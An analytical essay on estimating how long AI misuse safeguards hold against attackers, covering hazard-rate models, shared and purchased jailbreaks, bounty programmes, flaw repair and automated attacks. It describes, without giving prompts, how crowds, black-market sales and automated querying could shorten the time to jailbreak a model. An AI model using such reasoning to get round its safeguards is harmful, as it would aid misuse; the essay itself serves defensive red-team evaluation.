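Suppose a single attacker has a constant hazard rate and needs 1,000 hours on average to break a system. If N such attackers work independently, their combined hazard rate is N times as high, so the first break comes N times sooner on average. If 500 of them each work two hours a week, they put in 1,000 hours a week in total, so the first break takes one week on average. The chance of a break within that week is 63%, although each person's chance is only 0.2%.

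This calculation counts only work that differs from what others are doing. If the 500 people split into 50 groups, and everyone within a group tried the same things, the average wait would be ten weeks.

The effect of numbers changes if the hazard rate rises or falls during an attack. Engineers often describe such cases with a Weibull distribution, in which the chance that one attacker has still not succeeded after t hours is

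R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k)

The parameter η sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1.

The chance that N independent attackers have all failed is R(t) multiplied by itself N times:

R(t)^N = exp(−N(t/η)^k) = exp(−(N^(1/k) × t/η)^k)

This is the original curve with t multiplied by N^(1/k), so the first break comes N^(1/k) times sooner. The table below shows the effect of 100 attackers when one attacker needs 1,000 hours on average.

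| Shape k | First break comes sooner by a factor of | Average hours each attacker works before the first break | Chance that one attacker succeeds within 10 hours | Chance that at least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.1 (six minutes) | 13% | Over 99.99% |

The average time for one attacker is the same in every row, so a developer who knew only that average could not tell whether 100 attackers would need six minutes or 100 hours. The time they need depends on how often an attacker succeeds very early. With 500 attackers, the first break has an even chance of coming by the time a lone attacker would have had only a 0.14% chance of success. Five red-team times give a developer almost no evidence about events that rare.

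Suppose one person in 100 has an idea that breaks the system within an hour, while everyone else needs about 1,000 hours. If the developer hires five testers, there is a 95% chance that none of them has the idea. Among 500 real attackers, about five would have it, and the chance that nobody does is below 1%. The developer would need 299 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. A public contest can therefore find quick breaks that a small expert team misses, even if most participants are less skilled.

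Anthropic's demonstration gives a little evidence about the shape of the curve. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been less than 1%. The participants may have been learning, which would fit a k above 1. But Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers, and participants may have exchanged tips. Four successes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

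### When someone shares a break

Once an expert publishes or sells a reusable break, a novice only has to obtain and use it. This weakens the claim by Clymer and colleagues that individual red teamers are "more competent on average" than individual novice attackers.

Suppose the testers need 100 hours on average and a novice working alone would need 1,000. The testers are more competent, and 100 hours looks like a cautious estimate of the novice's effort. Now suppose 500 hobbyists, no more skilled than the novice, each attack the model for two hours a week, and the first to succeed posts the method online. On average, the first success comes after a week, and the novice can then find and copy the method in an hour. The red team's figure is now a hundred times too high, even though every tester is still more competent than every novice.

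The claim compares individuals, but a novice can use the work of whoever succeeds first. The safety case can rely on the testers' times only if the red team is at least as quick as the combined efforts of everyone whose methods novices can obtain.

A seller can make an expensive jailbreak affordable to novices by splitting its cost among many buyers. A jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours to develop, at $100 an hour, costs the seller $100,000. If 100 people buy it, the seller breaks even at $1,000 each, well within a novice's budget of up to $30,000.

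Groups can also share skill through training. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using only simple techniques that were already public. A novice may therefore have many methods to copy, rather than one that the developer could quickly block.

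Clymer and colleagues recognize that people with no harmful aim may find and share jailbreaks after release. Their hypothetical red team therefore keeps searching for months while the model is in use. The testers can use any working jailbreak that somebody posts, which shortens their measured times. The developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price is below what a novice might conceivably spend.

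This continuing search makes the claim about average competence much more useful. But the search covers only jailbreaks that the testers can find or buy. If a criminal group keeps a method secret, the red team's times to compromise won't fall, and the developer will continue to overestimate how long the group's members need.

### Choosing and rewarding the testers

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to state which attackers they have in mind, to have outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and to repeat the assessment after release. Clymer and colleagues build on these principles in an appendix about setting up a red team. They recommend using both contractors with a record of getting round safeguards and members of the public in a bounty programme, who bring a wider range of ideas.

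The contractors receive a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. The public participants earn money only when they get the model to fulfil harmful requests. Neither group should own shares in the developer or gain from the model's release, because they would profit from failing to break the model. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest from getting bored. This probably raises average skill, but it could remove someone whose unusual approach would eventually have worked, so the developer has to rely on the public programme for varied approaches.

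The testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as a misuser could, and they can use the internet, other AI models, crowd workers and a cash budget. The developer does not train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through routine fixes that it would also make after deployment. Further training on these attempts might make the safeguards better at stopping these particular testers, which would increase the measured time to compromise without a matching improvement in protection against other people.

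Testers may also start with the easiest requests, while a misuser needs answers in a useful order. Suppose a plan involves 30 requests. Five take 20 hours each to get past the safeguards, and the other 25 take one hour each. After 25 hours, a tester who starts with the easy requests has 25 answers, while a misuser who needs one of the hard answers first has only six. Both need 125 hours for all 30 answers, but the tester's curve overstates the misuser's early progress, which is safer than understating it.

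Clymer and colleagues also consider ways to make the test more or less strict. The developer could tell testers the correct answers in advance, which would shorten the measured times because testers would know exactly what is missing from the model's reply. A more realistic test would keep the answers secret and penalize wrong submissions heavily, because a misuser who acts on false information loses time.

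In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind gives the red team extra advantages to compensate for the much greater effort a bad actor might put in. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, because people who do both might overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in building.

Deciding how large the advantages should be is difficult. If 500 people each attack a model for two hours a week over ten weeks, they spend 10,000 hours in total. To match that in 100 hours, a red team would need advantages that made it a hundred times faster. A developer could estimate the gain by comparing teams that have the advantages with teams that don't, but it would need many attacks to measure a hundredfold difference with any precision. Inside information may also help more with carrying out an idea than with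 coming up with one, in which case the team could still miss the quick break that one person in 100 would find.

### Schechter's cost to break

A developer can also offer a prize to anyone who breaks its system and see whether somebody claims it. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability. This definition suits the problem of shared breaks because it concerns the attacker with the lowest expected cost, not the average attacker.

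Schechter reasons that if someone sells a way to break a system for $20,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so breaking the system costs at most $20,000. To show that it costs more than some amount, a company offers that amount for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less would profit by reporting it, so if nobody does, finding one probably costs more than the prize.

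Schechter's example is RSA, a security company that offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system. He thinks the unclaimed prize reassured customers and may have helped the system become a standard.

The inference from an unclaimed prize needs several conditions:

- Capable people know about the prize and can enter.
- They trust the company to pay.
- No rival buyer offers more.
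- The company has repaired every vulnerability it knows of.

Schechter adds that people must be able to report anonymously. If a tester sold a vulnerability cheaply to several buyers, one of them could then profit by reporting it to the company for the full prize.

Each condition changes how much work the prize justifies. Someone who values her time at $100 an hour and is certain to be paid will spend up to 250 hours on a $25,000 prize. If she thinks the company has only a one in five chance of accepting her claim, she will spend up to 50 hours. If only the first winner is paid and she has nine equally good rivals, the prize is worth $2,500 to her and justifies 25 hours. In that contest, an unclaimed prize is evidence only that each competitor expected the break to take more than 25 hours.

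The price also has to be high enough to compete with the combined offers of everyone who might buy the break. Schechter says that a system with a cost to break of $1,000 might adequately protect $100 from a thief, but only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Similarly, one novice with $30,000 could not match a developer's $50,000 bounty for a jailbreak, but ten novices paying $6,000 each would outbid the developer.

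### What have AI bounties shown?

In its first test of the Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and none of the 183 active participants won it in their 3,000 hours of work. By Schechter's reasoning, a break cost more than $15,000. The hours are stronger evidence than the reward. Even at $50 an hour, they were worth $150,000, ten times the top reward, so many participants were probably working for interest or reputation as well as money.

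In the public demonstration, Anthropic offered and paid $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. The four successful entrants received $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of work across all participants. If the winner would have sold the jailbreak to a criminal for the same price, breaking that version cost at most $20,000. But someone who enjoys a public contest might refuse to help a terrorist at any price, so a criminal might have had to pay more.

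Developers have since raised their prizes. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its updated classifiers. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. OpenAI offered $25,000 for jailbreaking GPT-5 and the same amount in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. In July 2026, it doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

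A higher reward is not by itself evidence of a stronger model. OpenAI might have raised the reward because nobody could win the old one, because too few people were trying, or because a successful attack would now do more harm. Its announcement does not give the number of claims, which a reader would need to tell these reasons apart.

Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, as Schechter's method requires, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme promised the full $25,000 only to the first winner. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that used several prompts to get all ten answered. Someone misusing the model needs the answers and would accept using several prompts to get them, so the $10,000 prize is the better guide to the cost of misuse.

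These programmes only partly meet the condition that capable people can enter, because both companies select applicants and require non-disclosure agreements. An unclaimed prize is therefore evidence about the people the company accepted, while Schechter's cost to break applies to any attacker. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through private campaigns.

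Red teamers may also distrust the developers who judge their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade submissions against criteria that participants can't see, and have an incentive to play down successful attacks. Anthropic's terms let the company decide, by its "sole criteria and discretion", whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn a reward. Some researchers decline to sign the agreements, and many publish their jailbreaks on X instead. Barton-Cooper also says that he emailed a universal jailbreak to the developer SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

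It's hard to know how many capable attackers stay away, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave are campaigning for a different system and part of their evidence is comments on an internet forum. But even if only a few do, an unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence, because the person who could break the system with the least effort may be one of them.

The online essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* discusses why an OpenAI bug bounty had given few rewards. At the time of writing, the programme had rewarded six reports since July 2025, with a recent average reward of $250. The writer thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems were already mostly robust, but also suggests that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI kept payments low. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by publishing how many people took part, how long they worked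 and how many reports it rejected.

Little is known about what rival buyers would pay for a jailbreak, but prices for software attacks suggest that some could pay far more than the jailbreak bounties do. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* (Vlcek) reports that brokers pay up to $9 million for an attack that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. Vlcek writes for a company that sells security tools, and such an attack may be worth much more than a jailbreak. However, even OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its own software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), which is more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

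Factors other than price also influence whether people look for flaws or report them. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the bounty company's work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concludes that price alone does not control the market for vulnerabilities. It recommends rewarding people who build tools for finding vulnerabilities, which it considers a more efficient way to reduce the number that attackers hold in secret.

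Schechter suggests raising the reward gradually until somebody claims it. The person who can find a break at the lowest cost risks losing the reward by waiting for it to rise, because the person with the next-lowest cost might claim it first. If a $50,000 reward went unclaimed for three months and a $75,000 reward was claimed within a week, the developer could estimate that finding a break cost between those amounts. The developer would still have to show that the same people knew about both offers and had enough time to respond to the first.

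## How long does a measured time stay valid?

A red team's time to compromise applies to one version of a system, attacked with the methods its testers knew. After the test, the developer changes the safeguards, attackers get better tools, and people publish methods that others can reuse. The AI Security Institute expects new ways of evading a model's safeguards to emerge once the model is in use, and more people to try them. Repairs to the safeguards tend to lengthen the time to the next break, while the other changes tend to shorten it.

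A new version of the safeguards needs a new test. In January 2026, Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers++, the successor to the classifiers that its red teamers had attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a check on the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Red teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the new system, and no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. By the rule of three, the lower limit on the mean time to compromise is about 570 hours. Adding the earlier 3,000 hours would raise this limit to about 1,570, but those hours tested a different design. An analyst can instead use them in a prior, because they are a reason to expect the successor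 to be strong.

### Does fixing flaws make the next break slower?

Between versions, developers usually repair the flaws that testers report. How much a repair helps depends on the flaws that remain. Suppose one system has an easy flaw that takes 10 hours to find on average and a hard one that takes 1,000. Another system has a thousand flaws, each of which takes 10,000 hours to find on average. Testers would first break either system after about 10 hours. Once the developer fixes the easy flaw in the first system, the next break takes 1,000 hours on average, but after one repair to the second system, the next break still takes about 10. The time between successive breaks is therefore better evidence of progress than the time to the first break.

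Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived a limit that holds for any mixture of easy and hard flaws. Suppose flaw i causes failures at a constant rate λᵢ, and the developer fixes it the first time it does so. The chance that it is still there after time t is exp(−λᵢt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

λᵢ exp(−λᵢt)

An easy flaw has probably gone by then, and a hard one adds little even if it remains. The contribution is largest when λᵢ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t), with e ≈ 2.718. For N flaws, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

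N/(e·t)

If a system starts with 20 flaws, then after 1,000 hours of attack and repair the expected rate is at most one break per 136 hours. After 2,000 hours, it is at most one per 272 hours. The developer needs an estimate of N, the number of flaws at the start, but doesn't need to know how hard any of them is to find.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked the limit against an experiment on three programs containing 31 distinct faults. Most of the times to failure were longer than the predicted minimum. They expect the limit to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software, but it can be far more pessimistic when testing has barely begun. For Anderson's system with a million obscure bugs, the limit after a million hours of testing is one failure every 2.7 hours, while the true rate is about one every 1,000 hours.

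The result needs three assumptions:

- Removing one flaw does not change the failure rates of the others.
- Each flaw's failure rate stays constant, because the pattern of inputs does not change.
- The developer detects and corrects a flaw as soon as it causes a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when these assumptions fail. A faulty repair can introduce a new flaw, which testing has had less time to remove. If the repair took place at hour 900, the new flaw could contribute up to ten times as much to the failure rate at hour 1,000 as any original flaw, but only about 10% more by hour 10,000. If a flaw has to cause d failures before anyone diagnoses it, they estimate that the limit is d times as high. When people start using a previously unused part of the system, that part has had no testing, so the failure rate can jump until testing catches up.

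The assumption of constant rates is especially doubtful for AI safeguards. If a new tool lets attackers find every remaining flaw ten times faster, the limit in the example immediately rises from one break per 136 hours to one per 14. The earlier repairs still help, because attackers can't exploit flaws that have been removed.

The assumption about detection also limits which hours count towards t. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so a developer should count only the hours of people whose successes it would learn about. The developer should also check that its repairs work. Clymer and colleagues suggest that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer create several variations of it and give each to a different tester. This yields more evidence about repairs than waiting for each tester to find a jailbreak independently.

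### What happened to OpenBSD?

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested whether years of repairs had made it harder to break OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security a high priority. For each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, Ozment and Schechter identified the version that introduced it. The earliest version studied already contained 87 of them.

Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The best-fitting statistical model estimated that the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to 42 days at the end, and that about a third of the original vulnerabilities were still unreported. Half of the reported ones had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years.

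More than seven years of repairs about doubled the time between reports of the original flaws. Meanwhile, developers introduced the other 53 vulnerabilities in later versions. A developer that keeps adding features can steadily fix old flaws without making the whole system harder to break.

The counts also depend on how hard people looked. Ozment and Schechter could not adjust for effort because vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched or for how long. If half as many people had searched in the second half of the study, reports could have halved with no change in the software. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the library's developers became far more active and had fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known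 vulnerabilities may mean only that a project makes little effort to find them. Red-team logs avoid this problem because they record the effort.

Other studies disagree about whether software becomes more secure with time. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter object that his database did not reliably record when each vulnerability first appeared. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing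 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more staff find more flaws, or that more flaws require more staff.

Repairs probably make the next break slower, but judging by the OpenBSD figures, the improvement can take years. A developer should measure the effect of its repairs before claiming a longer time to compromise.

### How long can a flaw stay secret?

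Public reports leave out flaws that their finders keep secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes programs to exploit them. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survived for 6.9 years on average before someone else found and disclosed its vulnerability. A quarter lasted no more than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. The group that wrote the exploits took a median of 22 days to write one, not counting the search for the vulnerability, so the average exploit was usable for over a hundred times as long as a typical one took to write.

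In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock, and over the whole 14 years they disclosed 40%. If jailbreaks were rediscovered at a similar rate, a developer could fix everything its red team reported for a year and still have only about a 6% chance of closing a particular jailbreak that a criminal had found.

These figures come from one supplier, and others in the trade dispute them. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, who had seen an average life closer to one year and a maximum of three. In Ablon and Bogart's own data, seven exploits based on vulnerabilities the group had bought from outsiders became public after 1.4 years on average. That average leaves out any that survived, so it understates how long such exploits last.

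A jailbreak for a model that runs on the developer's computers may stop working much sooner than a software exploit. The developer's monitoring covers every use of the jailbreak, whereas a software maker may see nothing when an attacker uses an exploit on a victim's machine. The developer may also replace the model within months. Similarly, programmers removed 21 of the private group's vulnerabilities while revising code, without anyone publicly identifying them as security flaws. Still, a developer can't assume that an old jailbreak will fail on a new model, and has to test it there.

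### What should replace human hours?

The AI Security Institute believes that the automated attack it announced in February 2026 was the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming. Human hours are a poor measure of such an attack, because rerunning it takes almost no human work.

The tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ show how much it matters whether effort is measured in hours or attempts. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that the 1,700 hours of testing included 198,000 attempts, or about one every 31 seconds. A program that made ten attempts a second would reach the same number in five and a half hours. Its attempts might be worse than an expert's, so the same number of attempts does not make the tests equivalent, but counting only hours in a safety case would make them look very different.

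Queries are a useful unit for a model that the developer runs, because the developer can count and limit them. Each blocked query also gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. Compute is more useful for a model that attackers can download.

Expressing these costs in money lets an evaluator add them to wages and the price of new accounts. Suppose an automated attack needs 50,000 queries at two cents each, or $1,000. The safeguards block half of the queries, and the developer bans an account after 100 blocks, so the attacker uses up 250 accounts. If a new account costs $40, the accounts add $10,000. If stricter identity checks raise the price to $200, the accounts add $50,000, and a novice with $30,000 can no longer afford the attack, even though the classifiers are no stronger.

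A cost in dollars also goes out of date. If an attack costs $40,000 today and the price halves every year, it will come within the novice's budget in five months. Better safeguards could push the price up again. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, expects attacks to become more complex where adversaries are dedicated. A safety case that uses any of these units should therefore give the date of the measurement and the rate at which the figure is expected to change.

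### Responding before the risk crosses the threshold

Because attack times go out of date, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer follow three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the model's capabilities and safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. After release, it keeps testing.
3. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

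They prefer continuous to periodic testing, because a developer that tests periodically has to estimate how much the risk could rise between tests. They also recommend practising the response before release. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and a developer would replace it with a cautious estimate of its own response time.

Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough using their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak. Misuse attempts start at random times, and the jailbreak appears on a chosen day. People already partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. Over many simulated deployments, the rate of successful attempts rises after the jailbreak and then levels off. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that needs a month to respond after noticing the jailbreak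 has two months to notice it.

How soon the risk crosses the threshold depends on how much work an attack needs. Suppose nobody can succeed in less than 12 weeks with an unguarded assistant, and safeguards raise this to 48. Someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears needs 12 weeks, so a response from the developer within four weeks stops them. But someone who has already worked for 40 weeks has made as much progress as they would have in ten weeks without safeguards, so they need only two more. Such people may be rare. If time budgets are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten weeks, only 4% of attempts last 32 weeks, the point at which a jailbreak would leave four weeks of work.

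In the earlier worked example of misuse risk, an attacker could succeed in the first week, and a universal jailbreak would then make every attempt four times as fast. The expected number of successes would immediately rise from 0.22 to 0.89 a year, which is above the threshold, and no response plan would be fast enough to prevent this.

The simulation makes three assumptions of its own:

- **Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves as if it had none.** This is cautious, because account bans or other measures might still work.
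- **How fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on their current chance and on the assistant.** This could understate the risk. Someone who has prepared everything except one blocked answer might finish within a day of the jailbreak's release.
- **The jailbreak does not change the number of attempts or their timing.** A widely publicized jailbreak could attract new attackers who all start in the same week.

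Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of threats that need only a few days to cause large-scale harm, since a response that takes a month would come weeks too late. The developer would have to respond within hours or prevent the jailbreak from appearing at all.

### How much of the time is the system open?

A developer that repeatedly finds and closes breaks can estimate how often its system is open to attack. If new breaks appear at random, on average every b weeks, and each stays open for c weeks, the share of time with at least one open break is

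1 − exp(−c/b)

If a new break appears every eight weeks on average and each takes two weeks to close, the system is open 22% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of being there while a break is open. Over ten weeks that chance is 78%, although the attacker also has to learn about the break.

Closing breaks faster can be as effective as making them rarer. If the developer closed each break in two days, the system would be open 3.5% of the time. To get the same result by strengthening the safeguards, the developer would have to make breaks seven times rarer, or one every 56 weeks on average.

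These figures hold only if the developer notices every break. Suppose it misses one in ten, and the missed breaks stay open until it replaces the model after a year. The system is then open for about 41% of the year instead of 22%. Closing the other breaks in two days instead of two weeks would reduce the 41% only to 29%.
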